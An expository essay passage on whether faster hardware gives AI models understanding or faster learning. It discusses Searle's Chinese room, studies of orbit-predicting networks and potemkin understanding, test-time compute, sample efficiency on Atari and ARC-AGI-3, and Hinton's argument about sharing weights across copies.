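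In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described how AI researchers disagree about whether language models can understand language. They cited a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Those who think models can understand point to how much the models can do. Their opponents reply that skill with words is different from having concepts of the things words describe, and some add that such concepts require a body. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems.

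### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle rejected both accounts in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out other shapes, which native speakers read as sensible answers. He performs well on new questions, and the rulebook might contain a detailed model of the things discussed, yet he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

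The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system. The whole room, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese, just as a brain may understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply say the memorised program would amount to a second mind, whose knowledge the man could not access.

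Chalmers holds that a machine that copies a mind's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, also copies the important inner aspects of that mind. His argument does not cover a program that produces the same answers by a different method.

A man in a real Chinese room could run a language model by hand, but very slowly. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 billion arithmetic operations for each token. At one operation a second, without sleeping, he would take almost 2,000 years to produce a single token, while the fastest hardware produces over 3,000 tokens a second. Both follow the same rules in the same order, so if the slow version lacks understanding because it only follows rules, the fast version lacks it too.

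Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) that this slowness misleads people. A man who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, because he would have to wave it hundreds of trillions of times a second to produce any that is visible. The darkness does not disprove that light is an electromagnetic wave. Similarly, a very slow room may seem to lack understanding only because nobody can picture such a process at its normal speed.

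Running Searle's Chinese room faster would not give it the understanding he thought it lacked, although it might change how people judge it. Speed matters more if understanding is defined by performance, because nobody can hold a conversation at one token every 2,000 years. No test of behaviour could satisfy Searle, but experiments can show whether a system that gives correct answers uses a working model to produce them.

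### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network trained to make Kepler's predictions would also learn Newton's law.

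Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a new task. They trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is:

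F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had already worked out masses, distances and forces to predict orbits should need only a few examples, but the network's predictions were poor.

To find out what rule the model was following, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which force does not depend on distance. As a check, they repeated the procedure with a very simple method that had access to the true masses and positions. The search then found Newton's law all five times, so the data and the search were adequate.

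The same team found something similar in the board game Othello. Their networks almost always proposed legal moves, but when one had to reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had retained just enough information about the board to propose legal moves. This partial information was still useful for another task. With further training, a network that had learned from Othello games could tell which player had more pieces 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same kind of network without the earlier training on games.

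Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. The masses do not change within a solar system, so anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can work out every missing force from a single known one. Most of the models' answers were poor, although such models were trained on a lot of text about gravity. But the instructions did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem rather than to understand gravity.

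*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the orbit network failed partly because of its design. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training it had no information about which positions were close together. Liu and Sanborn's team used ordinary numbers instead and added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes.

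With these two changes, the network predicted orbits accurately but still hadn't learned Newton's law of gravity. When it was given the last 100 positions, its internal numbers matched the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but matched the force only fairly well. So Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions. Two positions show a planet's speed and direction but not how its path is bending, so the network has to calculate the sun's pull. Its internal numbers now matched the force almost perfectly (an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the ellipse less well.

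The network that computed forces predicted orbits less accurately than the one that fitted ellipses, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors. A test of prediction alone would therefore have favoured the ellipse-fitting network, which lacked the mechanism. Liu and colleagues expect the force-computing network to do better on unfamiliar problems, but they measured only what it had stored and did not repeat Vafa's test of whether it would use the force in a new task. They also gave it two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, which nobody knew before Newton.

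This matters for step 3 because faster hardware would only have made the original network produce the same orbits sooner. More training data helped Liu and colleagues' networks learn where positions lie in space, but with diminishing returns, and using fewer symbols helped far more. A change in the network's design made the difference, much like Vinge's rewiring of the dog.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

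An exam can test people's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the same exam is a fair test of a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. A model that can answer the exam questions but still gets the concept wrong in a way no person would has what they call *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

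"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model was then tested on using the concepts it had defined correctly. The models were wrong about 27 per cent of the time when judging whether an example fitted a concept, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme.

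These error rates are high, but the comparison with people is weaker than the rest of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but did not measure how often people who can define "Pareto optimality" fail to construct an example of it, as many students probably do. The seven models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

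Newer tests have found similar gaps, but not consistently. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character knows with how well they use that information. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed box of cereal that has gone mouldy. A model may answer correctly that she doesn't know about the mould, but still predict that she will complain instead of paying. On one set of such questions, a Llama model recognised the character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. On a second set, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model did better at application than at recognition. Because the gap varies so much between tests, it probably depends partly on how the questions are asked.

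*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests reasoning models on puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to new ones. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below". The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the puzzles. Models often found a rule but did not apply it consistently, and they did worst on concepts that require comparing objects. *PotARCin* (2026) applies the potemkin idea to the same family of puzzles, because the usual scoring checks only whether the final grid is correct.

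Within each family of models, the larger ones scored higher on these puzzles. That pattern did not hold between families. The older Qwen3-32B is slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B but got only 10.5 per cent right. Faster hardware alone would not raise a score. Gemma 4 31B got 58 per cent right, and Nvidia's rack would produce the same answers about 160 times sooner than the hobbyist's three old GPUs. The model could score higher only if it used the time saved to think for longer.

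### What extra thinking time buys

*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses to produce a single answer after its training is over. A model can use more of it by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, making several attempts and choosing one, or searching through possible moves as a chess program does. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Faster hardware lets a model do more of this computation in the same time. At 54 tokens a second, a model can write about 3,200 tokens of reasoning in a minute, and at 750 tokens a second it can write 45,000.

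In an early study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far thinking during a game can replace training. He trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Each program combined a trained network, which suggests good moves, with a search that tries them out. Jones found that a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

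Conversely, a program with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search to play as well. If the pattern held that far, a thousandfold advantage in speed would make up for roughly 350 times less training. But Hex suits search unusually well, because the program knows the rules exactly and can always tell who has won. A model that reasons about gravity or a shopper's beliefs has no such way to check its answers.

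Mancoridis and colleagues tested both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the same base, so their results allow a comparison without a referee. They doubled the error rates for yes-or-no tasks so that guessing would score 1, but the table gives the undoubled rates.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits a concept | 28.5% wrong | 23.5% wrong |
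| Writing an example | 38% wrong | 39% wrong |
| Editing an example | 36% wrong | 52% wrong |
| Judging an example that it wrote itself | 6.5% inconsistent | 2% inconsistent |
| Grading its own answers to questions it wrote | 19% inconsistent | 25% inconsistent |

Reasoning made the model more consistent about its own examples, but no better at writing them and worse at editing them. The small gain in the first row could be chance. Results for OpenAI's models were similarly mixed. The reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself about its own examples 1.5 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for GPT-4o, but did worse on the last task, with 33 per cent against 23. A reasoning model may write harder questions for itself, which could explain the last row but not the editing result. The two DeepSeek models also differ in their training, so the table does not isolate the effect of thinking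 time.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* includes step-by-step reasoning among several remedies for the gap between recognising a belief and using it, and concludes that models can recover part of the lost accuracy. This suggests that some failures occurred because the models did not use knowledge they had, a problem that more time should fix. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also favours reasoning, but it reuses stories published in 2023 and acknowledges that newer models may have seen them in training.

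Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues asked models simple questions with irrelevant details added. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, with a 61 per cent probability that they are of particular varieties, and the model must say how many fruits the person has. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often such details distracted them. OpenAI's reasoning models were better at ignoring the details but tended to mistake a question for a famous problem it resembled.

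### When time can stand in for ability

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in every hundred attempts, on average, and a program can check each answer, as it can for a formal proof. In 300 attempts, the model has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one right. A model that is 300 times faster can make all those attempts in the time a slower one needs for a single try, so speed is almost as good as ability in this case. More attempts do not help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

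Many questions have no such checker. The model can then answer repeatedly and choose the majority answer. If it is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and its attempts are independent, a vote of 101 attempts will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if it is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote will be right only about 2 per cent of the time, so the extra thinking makes it less accurate. In practice, attempts by one model share many of the same mistakes, so voting helps less than this when the model is right more often than not.

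A single long chain of reasoning has a different weakness, because every step can introduce a mistake. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake. Extra steps are worth having if the model can notice its errors and go back to correct them, but otherwise they add more chances to go wrong.

More time can therefore make up for lower ability in Hex, formal proofs and programming problems with good tests, provided the system sometimes finds the right move or idea. It helps much less when all of the system's ideas come from a faulty model of the problem. Vafa's orbit network, for example, could have kept producing force predictions indefinitely without following Newton's law.

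A person who thought much faster might still not understand what a far better mind could. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out any computation that a computer can, including one that amounts to such a mind. Extra speed would shorten that work, but the person would first need the program, and finding it may take an idea that he never has, however long he thinks. Even if he had the program, he could produce its answers without understanding them, like the man following a rulebook in Searle's Chinese room.

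## How fast machines and people learn, per experience and per hour

Machines already learn some things faster than people by one measure and much more slowly by another, so the answer to step 4 of the argument depends on the measure. By late 2026 the best AI agents could work out an unfamiliar video game in fewer moves than people need, but they probably needed hours of computing to do it. A large language model is trained on about a hundred thousand times as many words as a person hears in a lifetime, and the training takes months.

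### Thirty-nine days of Atari

*Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) describes DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games from only the screen and the score. It used *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. DQN trained on each game for 200 million frames. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours of play, or 39 days without a break. The professional games tester who provided the human scores practiced each game for about two hours. DQN had about 460 times as much experience, but it reached three quarters of the tester's score on only 29 of the 49 games.

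The ranking can flip if we count calendar time. Suppose engineers run a thousand copies of a game at once, each at normal speed, and the training keeps up. They would collect 926 hours of play in 56 minutes. On a game where DQN matched the tester, it would learn in about half the tester's time from the same amount of experience as before. DQN would then have better wall-clock learning speed, although the tester would still have better sample efficiency.

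Later programs also closed the gap in experience. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) presented EfficientZero, whose median score on 26 Atari games was slightly above the human one after about two hours of game time. It learned to predict what would happen next in a game and used the predictions to test moves before making them, much like Vinge's "what if" trials. But the human score comes from a tester with little practice, so a program that beats it may still play far worse than an expert.

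A program can learn from even less if it starts with good guesses about what kinds of rules games have. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, gave people and a program 15 lives to get through four levels of each of ten simple video games. By their account, ordinary reinforcement learning takes millions of steps to become proficient. Their program instead keeps 20 candidate rulebooks, such as "yellow kills the player; remove everything green to win", and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

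P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Here T is a rulebook, E is what has happened in the game so far, and L is any written advice from an earlier player. P(T) is higher for rulebooks with fewer rules. If a yellow square kills the player once, every rulebook in which yellow is harmless loses most of its weight. The advice "Avoid yellow" also raises the weight of rulebooks in which yellow is deadly, before anyone has lost a life. Colas and colleagues found that such advice sped up learning for both people and the program.

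The program had a considerable head start because it searched for rules written in the same language that the games' designers had used, so its success is weak evidence of how it would learn a completely different kind of game. It still had to find the right rules, and a game with five objects has more than 10²⁰ possible rulebooks.

### A hundred thousand times as many words

In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the physicist Surya Ganguli (2026) estimated that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about 100 million. He also estimated that a person would need around 240,000 years to read the model's training text, which is correct for someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours a day. A child who hears 20,000 words a day takes almost 14 years to hear 100 million. The child therefore uses a hundred thousand times fewer words than the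 model, but the model processes its training text in much less time than those 14 years.

This comparison overstates the gap, because a large model also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of medicine and law. Nobody knows how few words it would need just to speak English as well as a ten-year-old.

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train a language model on at most 100 million words, comes closer to testing that. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests of grammar and other language tasks than models trained on trillions of words. These tests cover only a small part of what a teenager can do with language. Entrants could also train on the same text many times. In the 2024 round, Hu and colleagues found a strong relationship between how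 much computation an entry used and its score, so extra computing may have made up for some of the missing words.

Children also take in much more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 20 megabytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times his estimate of 2 × 10¹³ bytes for the text used to train a large language model. But the ratio depends on the assumed rate, and LeCun has since used one about ten times lower. Much of the data is also repetitive. Someone who stares at a wall for a minute receives over a gigabyte at the higher rate but learns almost nothing.

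Ganguli accepts that sight and bodily experience matter, but he doubts that they explain the gap. He isn't sure how looking at more scenes and objects could have prepared people to discover quantum mechanics and general relativity within about ten generations of Newton. Blind children also learn language, as did Turing's example, Helen Keller. BabyLM offers weak evidence for the same view. In its 2024 track for models trained on both images and text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models, though perhaps nobody had yet found a good way to use the images.

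Ganguli puts more weight on teaching. If parents taught a child the way engineers first train a language model, they would read her random sentences from the internet and tell her the next word each time. He thinks no child could learn much this way. Children get their lessons in a sensible order and do their own experiments. If he is right, part of the hundred-thousand-fold gap comes from how engineers teach models, and they could narrow it without faster chips.

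### What people already know

Evolution may also have given children a head start that the word count leaves out. The size of the genome limits that head start. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights holds more than a thousand times as much. So genes can't contain anything like an encyclopaedia, though they can specify how a brain is laid out and what a baby pays attention to.

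The AI researcher François Chollet calls the basics that all people share "core knowledge". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as the idea of an object and elementary arithmetic with whole numbers. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, whether they are born with it or learn it early.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a video game. They made a simple platform game with ladders and enemies, then changed its appearance without changing how it worked. In one version, plain blocks of colour replaced recognisable things. In others, ladders no longer looked climbable, or things of the same kind no longer looked alike. People finished the original in about two minutes but took over 20 when certain cues were missing. General assumptions,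 such as that the screen contains distinct objects and that similar things behave similarly, were critical.

A tenfold slowdown is large, but much smaller than DQN's 460-fold disadvantage. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the games were different and changing the graphics can't make an adult forget what an object is. Still, visual cues probably explain only part of the human lead.

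Designers can also build assumptions into a machine. Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC, typically with three examples of the rule. CompressARC, a network by Liao and Gu with only 76,000 weights, starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20 per cent of one set of puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. Two people who tried another set scored 97 and 98 per cent, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. The network learned from as few examples as a person does, but it was about forty times slower and failed on most puzzles.

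### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Whether evolution and childhood count as training depends partly on how we define training. A more practical test is to give an adult and a fully trained model the same new problem and count only what each does from then on. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a set of games for this purpose and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

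Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no instructions and have to discover even what counts as winning. Nothing on the grid changes while they think. In one public game, ls20, the player carries a symbol and has to change it to match a target before running out of energy (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Schema*, 2026). One way to change the symbol is to touch a marker that rotates it.

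Every game is meant to have at least six levels. A player may get through the first by luck, but random play should succeed less than once in 10,000 tries on any other level. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything similar to existing video games. They also considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

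The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and have different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should be of limited use.

To set the human standard, the foundation paid members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without preparation. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two people finished every level. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who cleared it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did.

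The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. Someone who gives up on level 4 has no effect on the baseline for level 5, which comes only from the people who got that far. An average member of the public would probably score well below 100 per cent.

### Scoring a level

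If the baseline for a level is h moves and a model clears it in a moves, its score for the level is:

level score = the smaller of (h ÷ a)² and 1.15

Suppose the baseline for level 4 is 30 moves and the model takes 50. It scores (30 ÷ 50)² = 0.36. With 60 moves it would score 0.25, and with 300 only 0.01. If it cleared the level in 20 moves, the squared ratio would be 2.25, but the score is capped at 1.15 so that a single lucky shortcut can't make up for poor play on several other levels.

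Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, which makes 21 in a game with six levels. Suppose the model equals the baseline on the first three levels, scores 0.36 on the fourth and gets stuck on the fifth. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 21 = 0.35, or 35 per cent

A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels cleared, which here is 10 ÷ 21, or 48 per cent. The final score is the average over all games.

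### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

These are results on hidden games, from the foundation's own tests:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9% |

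Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when the games came out. The foundation stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so any level a model clears is worth at least about 4 per cent. Its overall score of 0.5 per cent means it cleared almost no levels. A model would get about that much by finishing the first level at human speed in one game out of ten and doing nothing else.

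GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is harder to interpret. A model could get about that score by clearing every level with 26 per cent more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline's move count but getting stuck near the end of most games.

Astra's two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. On the Standard harness, every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. One grid has 4,096 cells, so a full record of past grids soon exceeds the text a model can take in at once. The Provider Adapter harness handles this record with methods OpenAI designed. The model was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from better use of what it had already seen. The foundation published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and treats the lower Standard score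 as the fair comparison between models.

Some of the rise since March may also reflect familiarity with this kind of game. Zeng and colleagues list when each model's training data ends. For the two highest scorers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, that was after the public games came out, and for the other models in the table that they list, it was before. The hidden games would not be in the data, but discussions of the public ones could be. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 correctly used their colour code in its reasoning although the prompt didn't include it. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are also among the newest and most capable models, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much familiarity helped.

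Scores reported after September are mostly for the public games. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gives 54.8 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the five commercial models he compared. He also lists GPT-5.5 at 99.99 per cent with a provider's adapter, although it scored 0.4 per cent in the table above. The higher figure is self-reported and comes from easier games, so the adapter is only one possible reason for the difference.

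### Fewer moves than people

Several research teams have built harnesses that let a model use fewer moves than the human baseline. In Zeng and colleagues' system, also called Schema, the model writes a program that predicts the result of every move. The harness checks this program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to search for a route to the goal. It then plays the route one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. With Claude Fable 5, Schema cleared all 183 levels of the public games in 57 per cent as many moves as the human baseline. The model scored 58.7 per cent with an ordinary coding harness and 99.2 per cent with Schema.

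The team also removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered. On the ten longest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with the full system. When it had to describe the rules in prose instead of a program, it scored 58.8 per cent. Without the check after every move, it scored 52.4 per cent, because it kept following plans that had already gone wrong. In one level of ls20, the model's plan relied on refuelling twice at the same station. The model made 42 more moves after the first failed prediction, went back to the empty station and ran out of energy.

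*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports a larger reduction in moves. With its system, Claude Opus 5 cleared the 183 levels in 6,641 moves, 61 per cent fewer than the baselines. The foundation has released recordings of 340 first attempts by people on these games, 10 to 54 per game. Claude Opus 5 equalled or beat the best of these attempts on every game.

One level of the game tr87 shows where such savings come from. The player has to edit a set of translation rules so that one string of symbols turns into another in two stages. Earlier levels introduced two-stage translation and editable rules separately. The agent, this time running GPT-5.6 Sol, already had a program that covered both, and it found a solution by searching that program. It cleared the level in 24 moves, against a human baseline of 146.

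These results are impressive, but they don't show that machines now learn any new game in fewer moves than people. Some of the comparisons leave out the levels that the machine failed. Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, which runs an openly available model on a single graphics card, used a median of 0.77 times the human number of moves on the 143 public-game levels it cleared. The 40 levels it didn't clear were presumably the hardest for it, so leaving them out makes it look more efficient. Schema and Tycho avoid this problem in their best runs, because they cleared every level.

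All three teams got these results on public games, which developers can study. Lehmann and colleagues used five of the 25 games while developing their system. They also point out that the team behind Schema earlier scored 98.98 per cent by replaying low-scoring games with a second model and keeping the better result, which a person playing a game for the first time can't do. Sarbloh scored about 60 per cent on the public games but 16.53 per cent on hidden games played within the nine-hour limit of the foundation's competition. The hidden games are harder for people too, so the drop doesn't reflect overfitting alone.

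A harness can also help on one game but not on another. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of tr87, but on bp35 it scored 0 with or without the harness. Its developers had worked with three other games, so success on one unseen game does not guarantee success on the next.

Researchers disagree about whether models score low because they learn poorly or because they have trouble perceiving the grids. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. When it received the grid as numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves without finishing. It needed 12 to 24 moves with a picture, and 6 with a picture, a description of the shapes and the ability to run code. People need about 10. Banwait tried each form only once, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The foundation argues that the format can't be the main obstacle, because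 models with the right harness solve some games in the same format. But the Duke harness lets a model process the grids with code, which may be how it avoids the problem.

### Thinking time

*ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves that affect the game, so between moves a model can reason for hours, write programs and simulate thousands of positions without lowering its score. In one level of the game ka59, Lehmann and colleagues' agent searched all 6,888 positions that its program allowed and found no way to win, so one of its rules had to be wrong. The agent had assumed that every piston extends downwards. It then tried the idea that pistons extend away from the surface they are attached to. The first move of its new plan also tested this idea, and the agent cleared the level in 45 moves, against a baseline of 132. Few people could check thousands of positions in their heads, so most have to find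 out more by playing.

The token counts in *Tycho* allow a rough estimate of how long this thinking takes. GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all 25 public games in fewer than half the baseline number of moves and wrote about 15 million tokens, or 600,000 per game. At its standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, each game would take around three hours, more than twenty times the median of 8.1 minutes for successful human attempts.

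The fast version of the same model writes up to 750 tokens a second, so it would take about 13 minutes to write the tokens for one game. Faster hardware could therefore remove most of the model's disadvantage in time without changing how it learns. The estimate is low because it leaves out the time the model spends reading its input and running programs. The human median also covers all the candidate games, not just these 25.

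More thinking can also reduce how much experience a model needs. DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, gives players a limited number of lives. On its 21 public games, GPT-6 Astra with a basic harness won 11 at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. With Schema it won 19 at medium effort and lost 34 lives instead of 96. This matters for step 4 because fast hardware allows more thinking per move, so it may improve sample efficiency as well as speed.

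The trade has limits, because some facts can be learned only by playing the game. In the game sk48, Lehmann and colleagues' agent built a simulator that repeatedly reproduced every move it had seen. The agent had never seen a level end, so it had to guess the goal from symbols on the screen. It made long plans to reach one supposed goal after another, but after 314 moves it had not cleared any levels. Under a different policy for repairing its program, the same model cleared all eight.

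Zeng and colleagues' third test, MazeBench, allows a comparison by both moves and hours. It is a three-dimensional maze of 256 rooms containing 100 gems, with lifts, bridges and icy floors whose rules players have to discover. GPT-6 Astra played it with Schema for 36 hours. The human figures come from the top 50 players on the public leaderboard.

| | GPT-6 Astra with Schema | Top 50 human players |
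|---|---|---|
| Hours | 36 | 37.2 (average) |
| Moves | 27,819 | 65,876 (average) |
| Gems | 33 | 29 (median) |
| Rooms visited | 139 | 137 (median) |

The agent made about as much progress per hour as these players did, with fewer than half as many moves. This was a single run, and the agent saw each room as text symbols instead of a picture. The top 50 players are likely better than average, so most people would probably have made less progress in the same time.

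## How parallel hardware and copying speed up learning

A learner that needs a lot of experience can still learn quickly if many machines process that experience at the same time. This is how a language model trains on more text in a few months than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. But extra machines help less and less, because the model has to finish one update of its weights before it can begin the next.

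*The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the example of one GPU training a large model at 10,000 tokens a second. A trillion tokens would take it more than three years. Bigger models train more slowly. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), each GPU processed about 723 tokens a second while training a model with 70 billion weights. At that rate, a single GPU would need about 44 years for a trillion tokens, even if the model fitted in its memory. The 4,096 GPUs in the largest test would need about four days.

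### Data-parallel training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe the usual way to divide this work, which is called *data parallelism*. It repeats the same five steps:

1. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, holds an identical copy of the model.
2. Each copy receives a different share of the next batch of text.
3. Each copy predicts the tokens in its share and works out how every weight should change to reduce its errors. The method for this, *backpropagation*, starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers.
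4. The machines average the proposed changes, weight by weight.
5. Every copy applies the average, so all the copies are identical again.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in four copies of a model, and the copies propose changes of +0.04, +0.01, −0.02 and +0.05. The average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all four. If one copy processed a page about volcanoes and another a page about tax law, both pages have now affected every copy.

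Together, the four copies act as one model that processes four times as much data before each update, and they don't develop different expertise.

### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks this kind of sharing gives digital systems a large advantage over people. He argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of identical copies of a model can study different datasets and combine what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

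Hinton also compares how much information machines and people can share. Copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange roughly a trillion bits each time they average their changes, according to a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence carries only about a hundred bits, according to TeamDay's notes on his views, *Geoffrey Hinton*. At ten bits a second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for deliberate human output, a person would need over 3,000 years to pass on a trillion bits.

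People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains are wired alike and a synapse's strength is useful only with the particular neurons around it. Hinton calls computation that is tied to its hardware in this way "mortal computation". An analog computer could save a great deal of power by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, but what it learned would work only on those circuits and would be lost when they failed. A younger machine could learn from it only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Digital computers use more energy and need precise manufacturing, but any suitable machine can run the same weights.

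Hinton also says that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. Backpropagation needs an accurate account of how each part of a computation affects the output, which isn't available for an analog machine that relies on the unknown quirks of its circuits.

### What the bit counts leave out

Most of the bits that copies exchange encode small, repeated adjustments to the same weights, so the number of bits exchanged is larger than the amount of knowledge shared. Ganguli estimates that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words. At six characters a word, including the space, and about one bit a character, that text contains about 6 × 10¹³ bits of information. If the copies exchange a trillion bits at each of 100,000 updates, they exchange 10¹⁷ bits in total, more than a thousand times as much as the text contains.

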